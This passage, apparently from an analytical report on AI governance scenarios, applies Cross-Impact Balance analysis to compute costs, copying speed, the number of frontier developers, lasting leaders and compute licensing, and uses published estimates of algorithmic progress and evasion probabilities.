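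*An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) interprets the rules as styles of policy, from changing everything radically at once to solving one problem at a time. This interpretation works best for variables that a government controls. Nobody chooses how much computation the leading methods need, so for AI scenarios it is more natural to treat the rules as assumptions about which variable reacts first.

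Zhao also proposes a separate matrix for each period, which would suit AI because the effect of compute on licensing may change within a few years. For each period, he takes the consistent scenario that the most starting configurations lead to, then links these scenarios in sequence. Because he calculates each one separately, neighbouring periods can contain opposite extremes. He suggests extra weights or an expert vote to prevent this.

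### A passing state or a missing variable

The configuration of cheap copying, a few developers and no binding rules is close to the US federal position, leaving state laws aside. With the scores above, it is inconsistent by 1. The compute and developer states pass, but the regulation state fails because cheap copying gives a score of +1 to rules on use and 0 to no binding rules.

One explanation is that the situation won't last. Schweizer and colleagues interpret inconsistent scenarios as situations that tend to correct themselves, so the United States would be moving toward binding rules on use. The other explanation is that some influence outside the three variables prevents such rules. Great-power rivalry is an obvious candidate, because a government that fears falling behind may avoid rules that could slow its own developers.

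An analyst can add rivalry as a constant push on the regime, for example +2 for no binding rules and −1 for each of the other two states. Five configurations are then consistent:

- costly to lead and to copy, a few developers, no binding rules
- costly to lead and to copy, a few developers, effective compute licensing
- costly to lead but cheap to copy, a few developers, no binding rules
- costly to lead but cheap to copy, many developers, no binding rules
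- cheap throughout, many developers, no binding rules

The configuration that resembles the United States now passes, with a two-point margin on the regime. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the analyst chose the variable and its strength after seeing which result needed fixing, and almost any real situation can be made consistent this way.

A better test is to check what else the new variable changes. Here, no consistent scenario still includes rules on use. Yet the European Union faces the same rivalry and has adopted binding rules in its AI Act. Either the model overstates the influence of rivalry, or that influence differs between governments. If it differs, one global regime variable is too coarse, and the model needs a separate one for each major jurisdiction.

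The results depend heavily on the strength of the push. With a weaker push of +1, 0 and −1, seven configurations are consistent, and each of the three with rules on use has a counterpart with no binding rules. With a stronger push of +3, −1 and −2, only configurations without binding rules are consistent, which excludes licensing. In the five-configuration version above, licensing is consistent only because its score ties with the score for having no binding rules.

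Rivalry could also favour licensing, if governments saw frontier models as a security risk and wanted to control who trains them. Scoring that push as −1, −1 and +2 leaves three consistent configurations. Licensing still appears only with costly copying and a few developers, as in every version where it appears.

The scores can't show whether the American position is temporary, because succession has no dates. If copying stays cheap and the field stays small for several years without binding federal rules, a missing variable becomes the more likely explanation. An inconsistency of 1 could also be too small to mean anything. Weimer-Jehle's 2023 book treats an inconsistency as insignificant below a threshold that depends on the number of variables. Accepting inconsistencies of 1 in the original example would double the consistent set to eight, adding three configurations without binding rules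 and one in which a lasting leader coexists with licensing.

### How much depends on the scores

Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the consistent configurations unchanged. If one expert's scores are all double a colleague's, both therefore get the same set. The inconsistencies double as well, so a gap of 1 can be interpreted only relative to the scale the expert used.

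Changing the relative size of the scores can change which configurations are consistent. In the example, costly compute gives a few developers +2 and one lasting leader +1. If an analyst swaps these two numbers, a lasting leader replaces a few developers in the configuration with licensing. If both get +1 and many developers get −2, the version with a few developers and the version with a lasting leader are both consistent. A lasting leader is therefore missing from the consistent set only because of a one-point difference in one row, and nobody can estimate these influences that precisely.

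A simple way to test the whole example is to move one point from one state to another within a row, which keeps the sum at zero. There are 18 rows and six such moves in each, so 108 possible changes. A given configuration depends on only six of the rows, and thus on 36 of the changes. The numbers that would make each consistent configuration fail are:

| Consistent configuration | Changes that break it, out of 36 |
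|---|---|
| Costly to lead and to copy, a few developers, effective compute licensing | 4 |
| Cheap throughout, many developers, rules on use | 8 |
| Costly to lead but cheap to copy, many developers, rules on use | 14 |
| Costly to lead but cheap to copy, a few developers, rules on use | 16 |

None of the 108 changes on its own makes licensing consistent with cheap copying or with cheap training throughout, but two changes together can. For instance, if licensing pushed towards cheap copying instead of costly copying, and cheap copying had no effect on the regime, then the combination of cheap copying, a few developers and licensing would be consistent.

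So the finding about licensing is more robust than the one about the number of developers. But the test only covers small errors. An analyst who believes that cheap copying would frighten governments into strict licensing, and that they could enforce it, disagrees about the sign of a score, and changing scores by one point won't resolve that disagreement.

When experts disagree, averaging their scores can produce a matrix that none of them believes. Weimer-Jehle's 2023 book describes an alternative, in which the analyst evaluates each expert's matrix separately and sets a quorum for how many of them must support a scenario. This seems the better choice for AI scenarios because it shows which conclusions hold despite the disagreement.

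### Compared with the consistency matrix

All four consistent configurations are among the 15 that survived the matrix. The other 11 contain no pair judged impossible, but each has at least one assumption that the others support less strongly than an alternative. For example, a world with costly copying, a few developers and no binding rules is possible, but it is inconsistent by 3 because costly training and licensing support each other in these scores.

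All 11 could happen, so by Johansen's criterion they should stay in the set. Analysts can use the matrix to decide what to exclude and CIB to identify which remaining scenarios need an explanation. If they filter with CIB alone, they remove futures that are merely unstable or that depend on something outside the model. In this example, that includes the scenario that resembles current US federal policy.

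CIB mainly adds the direction of influence. A cell in the matrix can record that licensing and many developers don't go together, but not whether licensing reduces the number of developers or a large number of developers makes licensing fail. These two explanations have different consequences for policy. Weimer-Jehle shows that if all influences were symmetric, there would always be at least one consistent configuration, and changing one variable at a time could never lead to a loop. With directed influences, a set of scores may have no consistent configuration, only a loop.

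CIB also picks up indirect effects, which a table of compatible pairs would not show. In Weimer-Jehle's example of five acquaintances, two of the 243 possible configurations are consistent, and Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both. Neither influences the other, but their opinions depend on the same people.

CIB adds up influences between pairs of variables, so it can miss a contradiction between three assumptions. The scenario with cheap copying, a few developers and licensing fails with an inconsistency of 2, mostly because cheap copying is judged to hinder licensing. An analyst could reasonably set that influence to zero, since a regulator can still find the largest runs, and the inconsistency would then fall to 1. The scores leave out the actual problem, which is that followers can copy today's capabilities while staying below the licence threshold.

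This can be fixed in principle. Weimer-Jehle proves that CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states. He does this by building the logical operations AND and NOT out of scores, which may require auxiliary variables. His 2023 book also uses separate matrices for different contexts. In the licensing example, one matrix could apply if the regulator keeps lowering the threshold and another if it doesn't. But the analyst has to notice the interaction first.

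### Simulated expert panels

Scoring also takes a lot of work, because fifteen variables with three states each need 1,890 scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, an April 2026 preprint by Ross and Ross, used a language model to supply all of them for scenarios of Germany's energy transition to 2050. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed.

One model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. It chose the 15 variables, defined their states and scored the influences. The simulated experts had instructions to challenge each other and not to agree too quickly, but they had to agree on a single score for every cell. They also gave each score a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

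There were more than 14 million configurations, so Ross and Ross sampled possible paths instead of listing every consistent scenario. They ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps from 2025. Each run drew new scores around the agreed values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 where confidence was highest and 1.5 where it was lowest. This spread grew by half by 2050. They tested robustness with two kinds of random shock. One changed the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The other changed the impact balances during succession and partly carried over from one period to the next, so a disturbance could change which of two states was selected when their balances were close.

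Some variables, including public acceptance and the strictness of climate policy, could also change at random between periods, regardless of the other variables. A second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders, then picked one path from the results, and a third panel turned it into numbers for energy models. In the chosen path, climate policy becomes strict only in 2045, because of one of these random changes rather than the cross-impact scores.

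The study shows that a model can fill a large matrix and leave a written reason for each decision, a record that human workshops rarely produce. Other people can look up the reason for a particular score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words.

The robustness tests are less informative than they look because they measure only whether results hold when the scores vary around the values the model gave. They don't test whether those values are right. If the model wrongly scores an influence at +2 and gives that score high confidence, the simulation will almost never draw a negative number. The same model set the confidence levels, and the size of the shocks came from the simulated workshop, so the severity of the test depended on the judgement being tested. Ross and Ross define robustness as the share of runs in which a scenario stays consistent, but the paper doesn't report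 that share.

Ross and Ross also did not compare the scores with those of human experts. Agreement among the five simulated experts adds little support for the scores, because one model wrote all their arguments and any mistake it makes about energy policy can appear in all five. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts instead, which would help somewhat, although models trained on similar texts may share errors. They also acknowledge that a consistent scenario can still make an incoherent story, and they recommend that people check it.

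It would be useful to have human experts and several models separately score the same 54 cells in the AI example, then compare which configurations each matrix supports. Where they disagreed over the sign of a score, researchers would know to look for evidence. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the models were probably trained on much of what the experts have written about compute and regulation.

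## Cheap copying and a lasting leader

The consistency matrix ruled out a world in which copying is cheap and one developer still stays ahead for years. The case against that pair has four steps:

1. Once somebody reaches a capability, the compute needed to reproduce it falls quickly.
2. Rivals can get that much compute and learn the methods.
3. A developer leads only while it has capabilities that its rivals lack.
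4. So the lead expires once rivals have had time to copy.

These steps show that no single capability stays exclusive for long. But the leader may still keep its lead, because it may have a better model by the time rivals have copied the old one. Ruling out a lasting leader therefore also requires assuming that the leader doesn't develop new exclusive capabilities to replace the ones rivals copy. A monopoly could last only if that assumption is false, or if the second step fails because the leader keeps compute or methods away from everyone else.

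### How long copying takes

Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing. According to Pilz and colleagues, the company Mosaic claimed two years later to match it for a tenth of the price. Part of that saving came from cheaper chips. The calculation below counts only operations, not chip prices.

Suppose a leader trains a model with k times as much compute as a follower has, and the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, copying takes 1/gᵗ of the original compute. The follower has 1/k of it, so it catches up when gᵗ = k, which gives:

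t = ln k / ln g

Published values of g differ by up to a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues found a rate of about 3 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the results.

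| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Source | Years to copy with a tenth of the compute | Years to copy with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted mean | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a follower with a hundredth of the compute needs only twice as long as one with a tenth.

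Copying counts as cheap in the AI example if a follower can match a record within two years with a tenth of the compute. This requires g² to be at least 10, so g must be at least 3.2. The lowest estimate of g is just below that. If that estimate is right, copying is costly and the matrix allows a lasting leader, so the dispute is about the higher estimates.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates cover different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses data from 2012 to 2023 and looks only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Within that interval alone, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could take anywhere from 15 months to four years to match the leader's current performance.

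*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models on a single capability scale and then estimates how much of each gain came from compute. The result depends on how much capability rises when a developer adds only compute. Ho and his co-authors estimated this from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe. Two generations imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Following the most efficient models at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate from sixfold to ninefold a year.

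MIRI's analysis measures copying directly. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model. It covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. It also includes distilled models, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out. A follower can train on the leader's outputs, but the leader had no better model to learn from, so the compute needed to match an existing model can fall much faster than research at the frontier gets more efficient.

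In the full version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls twofold a year at one level and about 30,000-fold at another. A critic in the discussion objected that some lines start from models that used compute wastefully, such as xAI's Grok, which makes the next model to match them look extraordinarily efficient. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 five months later with less than a hundredth of its estimated compute. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 six months later with about an eleventh of its estimated compute. Both comparisons rely on speculative compute figures for the American model, but the choice of starting point clearly matters.

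The critic withdrew the claim that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model drove the result, after removing them lowered the weighted mean to 44 and left the median at 16. Two other problems remain. Newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The critic still expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year. The post's overall estimate is a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Across that interval, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would take between five months and more than three years to match the leader's current model.

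Past averages may also be a poor guide to the next few years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to a single change, the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which current language models use. At very small scales, total progress over ten years could be as little as 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. A small follower may therefore gain much less from published methods than it would at the headline rates.

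Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates nearly tenfold, and that better data may account for most of the improvement. If so, followers need good training data more than clever algorithms, and a leader's outputs are one source of that data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that agree on a rate of 3 or 4. One of the three is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. A catch-up rate is the right kind of number for judging whether a leader can last, because it includes the shortcuts that followers use. The median of 16 is a better working figure than 60, which depends more on a few extreme results.

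### The leader moves on

The access effect lets followers reach old capabilities more cheaply, but the performance effect improves what the leader can build with the same budget. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large investor reaches a capability first, then a company with a moderate budget can reproduce it, and eventually an individual can too. By then the large investor is far beyond that capability, even though nobody's budget has changed.

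The catch-up formula also gives the leader's lead in years. If budgets stay fixed, the follower always has what the leader had t years earlier. A short catch-up time therefore means that the follower is only a short time behind, but it can stay behind indefinitely even though it copies every model.

Budgets have not stayed fixed. If both developers increase their compute by a factor of s each year, the follower's lag is:

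lag = ln k / (ln g + ln s)

The lag is shorter than before because the leader's older models used less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year, which gives a rough value for s. Compute grows faster than cost because chips get cheaper.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Lag of a follower with a tenth of the compute, budgets growing 3.5-fold | Compute advantage needed to stay a year ahead, fixed budgets | The same, budgets growing 3.5-fold |
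|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 3-fold | 11-fold |
| 6 | 9 months | 6-fold | 21-fold |
| 16 | 7 months | 16-fold | 56-fold |
| 60 | 5 months | 60-fold | 210-fold |

By this calculation, a leader can stay a year ahead as long as it has at least g × s times the runner-up's compute, even if copying is cheap. The ratio that matters is therefore between the compute of the two largest developers. A leader with a hundred times a university's compute but only twice its closest competitor's won't stay a year ahead.

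The calculation leaves out the time a follower needs to work out the method and run the training, so real lags could be longer. It also assumes that performance doesn't reach a ceiling. If it did, as in Pilz and colleagues' example of programs that read handwritten digits, the original argument against a lasting leader would work.

### What recent measurements show

Open-weight models provide a regular public measure of how far followers are behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that these models had lagged by an average of four months since January, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The average gap on the index was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). In October 2025 Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

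The May figures of four months and 8 points seem inconsistent. The highest score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. Epoch AI's figure is only four months because it uses a lenient test, which resamples the benchmark data many times and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons. Requiring a higher score outright lengthens the lag to six months.

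Open-weight models may lag by even more than six months. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models to. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although the open models may look worse than they are if outside hosting companies run them badly.

All these lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The difference matters most just after the leader has made a large jump. In June 2026, according to yaroslavvb's calculation from a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But it scored 51, while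 the best closed model already had 60.

Open models show a similar lag in cyber capabilities. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months during most of 2025. It warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

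Later results suggest that such jumps are harder to copy. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei estimated in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, but ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals leading American models on key benchmarks. Kimi K3 was still well behind them on offensive cyber tasks when UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6–7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

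The lags help to narrow down g, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. If budgets grow 3.5-fold a year and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by six months, g is about 29. If the lag is eight months, g is only about 9. These figures are rough, but they fit fast copying better than the historical rate of 3.

### Counting developers near the frontier

The number of developers counted as being at the frontier depends on the time window used. The table applies three windows to Epoch AI's index in late May 2026. A developer qualifies if its best model scored at least as high as the model that led the index at the start of the window.

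| Window | Score to match | Developers that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 156.6 | OpenAI, Google |
| 6 months | 153.5 | The same, plus Anthropic and Meta |
| 12 months | 147.3 | The same, plus at least Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and xAI |

Anthropic falls short of the three-month cutoff by less than half a point and Meta by about 1.5 points. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, so both shorter windows support a count of two to four developers. The one-year window, which the AI example uses, gives at least eight. All of these counts fall under "a few developers", since "many" requires more than twenty. Kimi K3's release doesn't change this, because Moonshot was already within a year of the frontier.

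No developer qualifies as a lasting leader either. The top score on Epoch AI's index passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. In late May OpenAI was 2.7 points ahead of Google, a lead of two to three months at the recent rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. The ten best models it compared came from several companies and were within about 0.2 units of each other, on a scale where the frontier advances by 0.55 a year.

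This turnover doesn't show that cheap copying prevents a lasting leader. The companies that take turns in the lead all have very large budgets, so they would be close together even if copying were expensive.

### The case for a durable lead

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues in detail that developers with less compute can't fully catch up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), combined. To compensate, a follower needs methods that help it more than they help the leader, because a tenfold gap remains tenfold if both become three times as efficient.

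Copying published ideas often fails that test, because leaders can also copy from followers, especially if the followers publish their models. Copying can be fast, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But the follower still has to find out what works and then train a model, which takes perhaps another three months. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so catching up takes more compute than the final run alone.

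Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, favours followers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, and by much more on narrow ones, but probably not by the full factor of ten.

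Copying works less well when the student model is small. When DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 served as the teacher, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 80%, but a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29%. On an easier mathematics test, the same small student scored 84%, against 97% for R1. An easy benchmark can therefore fail to show most of what a student has not learned. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale trial and error by the student itself.

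Kimi K3 is evidence against relying too heavily on these limits. It ranked third on a widely used index despite Moonshot's far smaller resources. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* judges that distillation contributed relatively little. If that is right, preventing distillation would not have stopped this follower.

A leader could also keep its best models private or sell them only to selected customers. Rivals would then have no outputs to train on, and public indices would understate the lead. If the compute needed then fell 6-fold a year instead of 16-fold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be nine months behind instead of seven. But the leader would lose revenue it needs to pay for its next model.

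The compute gap may widen. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Suppose the leader's advantage starts at tenfold and doubles every year because the follower's budget grows more slowly. With g = 16, the lag increases from 7 months to 9 after one year, 11 after two and 13 after three, even though copying is cheap.

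Running models also takes compute. A follower with a copy of the leader's model but a tenth of its chips can serve far fewer users, and Pilz and colleagues note that large investors keep this advantage even when performance has reached a ceiling. Lower running costs partly offset this advantage. In UK AISI's tests, a long run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

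A company can stay dominant after losing its technical lead if its customers stay. A developer that builds its model into an existing search engine or office suite makes it harder for users to leave, and early profits help it grow. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes fierce competition among the leading developers of large models, but also economies of scale and scope that may push the market towards concentration. It identifies a risk that the market will tip towards one firm, and a separate risk from companies that control several stages of the supply chain.

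The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, so fast followers had not stopped its growth. They also consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that produced this growth. One executive told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged within a quarter because the leading models were too expensive, and another said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. Customers who mainly need a model for routine work have little reason to pay more for one that is six months ahead.

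AI-assisted research could have the largest effect on whether a leader stays ahead. A leader that runs more copies of a better model on its own research may improve faster, and can then use the improved model for further research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the effect as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, the lead could widen even with the same compute gap.

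Most of these advantages belong to several companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have large computing budgets, paying customers and models that they could withhold. These advantages could keep a group of rich developers ahead of everyone else, which would produce a world with a few developers. A world with a single lasting leader would also require one company to pull away from the rest of that group. AI-assisted research is the most plausible way for that to happen, because it could compound a small initial lead. A merger or a government programme that pooled the largest companies' compute could have the same result.

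### Which leaders are compatible with cheap copying

Whether the pair is contradictory depends on what the scenario means by a leader.

| Meaning of "leader" | Compatible with cheap copying? |
|---|---|
| The only developer that ever has a particular capability | No, if rivals are free to train and have some compute |
| The first to reach each new capability, by any margin | Yes, if it keeps spending more than its rivals and performance has not hit a ceiling |
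| At least a year ahead of every other developer for two years | Only with a very large compute advantage over the runner-up, or an equivalent advantage in research |
| The company with the most customers and revenue | Yes, even after its technical lead has disappeared |

A company that always has the best model does not control last year's capabilities, which others can already reproduce, possibly with too little compute to need a licence. Scenarios often treat having the best model as if it meant having sole control of a capability. If a scenario has one company's good behaviour keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for a decade, it contradicts the assumption that copying is cheap, however large that company's lead is.

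The matrix uses the third meaning. If budgets grow 3.5-fold, the leader needs about 11 times the runner-up's compute at the slowest rate that counts as cheap copying, and 56 times at the median rate of 16. How often the top position changes hands suggests that the leading companies are much closer than that, but the definitions allow such a gap.

The matrix should therefore mark the pair as strained instead of impossible, which raises the number of surviving configurations to 18. A scenario that uses one of the three restored configurations has to state the leader's compute advantage over its closest rival and explain why nobody with enough money closes the gap.

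## Many frontier developers and effective compute licensing

The consistency matrix also ruled out combining many frontier developers with effective compute licensing. Whether this is right depends on whether "many" means many licensed developers or many unlicensed ones. Aviation authorities certify hundreds of airlines and bank supervisors license thousands of banks, so a world with fifty licensed AI developers may be coherent. Fifty developers whom the licensor can't reach would contradict effective licensing, because an effective system would stop them.

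To tell these cases apart, an author has to say what developers need for training and who controls the supply of it.

### What a licensor has to control

The standard argument for regulating AI through compute comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare compute with data, algorithms and talent, and find that only compute rates highly on all four of these properties:

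- **Detectability.** Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that can cover several football fields. In 2023 there were only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4. Some could be hidden, though, and finding a data centre doesn't reveal what runs on it unless the owner monitors and reports this.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method.
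- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one is. Talent has no such measure.
- **Concentrated supply.** In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

A finished model is hard to detect, because individual copies run on little hardware and are easy to pass on. A licence meant to limit who has a capability therefore has to take effect before training ends.

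The next table applies the four conditions to the three states of compute intensity. The judgements are illustrative.

| Condition | Costly to lead and to copy | Costly to lead but cheap to copy | Cheap throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable runs | holds | holds for record-setting runs, weak for copies | fails |
| Excludable chips | holds | holds for record-setting runs, weak for copies | fails for hardware already in private hands |
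| Quantifiable compute | holds | holds | holds only for chips that inspectors can find |
| Concentrated supply | holds | holds, but followers may manage with chips they already own | no longer limits anyone |

Training runs quickly become harder to detect as the compute they need falls. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in training, a run of 10²⁶ operations occupies about 32,000 chips for three months, which is hard to hide. Over the same three months, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 320 chips, and a run of 10²² needs three or four, which fit in a single server.

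Control over who gets compute is already imperfect. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, even though the United States treats its export controls as a priority.

Growth in chip production partly offsets this. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, chips sold before a licensing scheme begins will make up 40% of all computing power sold by the end of its first year, and 16% by the end of its second. Old chips will therefore matter less for training record-setting models, but more for matching existing ones, because their capacity stays the same while the compute needed to match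 a given model falls.

Supply could also become less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI processors at over 90%, but Google's own chips have since become a serious alternative. Shipments through its partner Broadcom reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC manufactures both companies' chips, so a licensor could still enforce its rules through TSMC if no single designer dominated the market.

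### The odds that nobody evades

Some developers will try to evade any licence that costs them time or money. If each of n developers trains without permission with probability p in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is:

P(no evasion) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly probability for each developer | 5 developers, one year | 50 developers, one year | 50 developers, ten years |
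|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

If the risk per developer, p, is 2%, going from 5 developers to 50 greatly increases the total risk. But 50 developers at 0.1% each are safer than 5 at 2%, and the total risk is equal when the 50 are at about 0.2%. A licensor who can reduce p tenfold can therefore allow ten times as many developers at about the same total risk.

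p depends mainly on who controls the input. A company that can't obtain 30,000 chips without the licensor's knowledge is unlikely to complete a secret run, however much it wants to. The comparison with banks and airlines works for the same reason. An unlicensed bank has no access to the payment system, and an unlicensed airline can't get permission to use major airports, so supervisors don't have to trust thousands of firms separately.

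Detection during training also reduces p. Suppose inspectors have an even chance each month of noticing an unlicensed run, and the run takes three months. Only one attempt in eight succeeds, so an attempt rate of 2% becomes a success rate of 0.25%. The chance that none of the 50 developers succeeds then rises from 36% to 88%. If better methods shorten the run to a few weeks, most of this benefit disappears.

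The formula is easy to misuse because n must include everyone who could train above the threshold, with or without a licence. A regulator may have 50 compliant licensees while 5,000 other organisations own enough hardware. If each of those 5,000 has only a 0.1% chance of evading in a year, the chance that none of them does is below 1%.

Evasion by different developers may not be independent either. If a single weakness in chip controls lets every developer evade, more years will pass without any evasion than the formula predicts, but when evasion does occur, many developers will evade at once. This is worse for a scenario than occasional evasion spread evenly over time, because the regime could look effective for years and then collapse.

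The number of developers alone therefore doesn't rule out the pair. The arithmetic supports the matrix's "no" only if the licensor has weak control over chips, and weak control would be a problem with five developers too. If each developer has a 2% chance of evading the rules each year, the chance that five developers go a decade without an evasion is only 36%.

### How many models a threshold covers

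A licensor's workload depends on where the threshold is. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will use more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations in training. It projects the total compute that AI will use, assigns 30–40% of it to training released models, and divides that among runs of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts of the cumulative counts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

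| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contain every actual count for 2020–2023. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they fitted the model to data from 2017–2023, which include those years.

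Later counts fit the forecast so far, but they are a weak test of it. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 22 that it couldn't rule out, on a list that ends in mid-2025. Both 33 and 55 fall within the forecast interval for the end of that year. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. That is one below the interval's lower bound, but the list doesn't cover the second half of the year.

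These estimates are uncertain. Where developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and the results are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶, so that model could easily be below the threshold. Outsiders can't apply a compute threshold precisely, so a licensor would need developers to disclose their figures or data centres to report them.

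Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It projects more than 200 by 2030. The estimate of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the end of 2026, but both forecasts use the same database of notable models, so gaps in that database could affect both.

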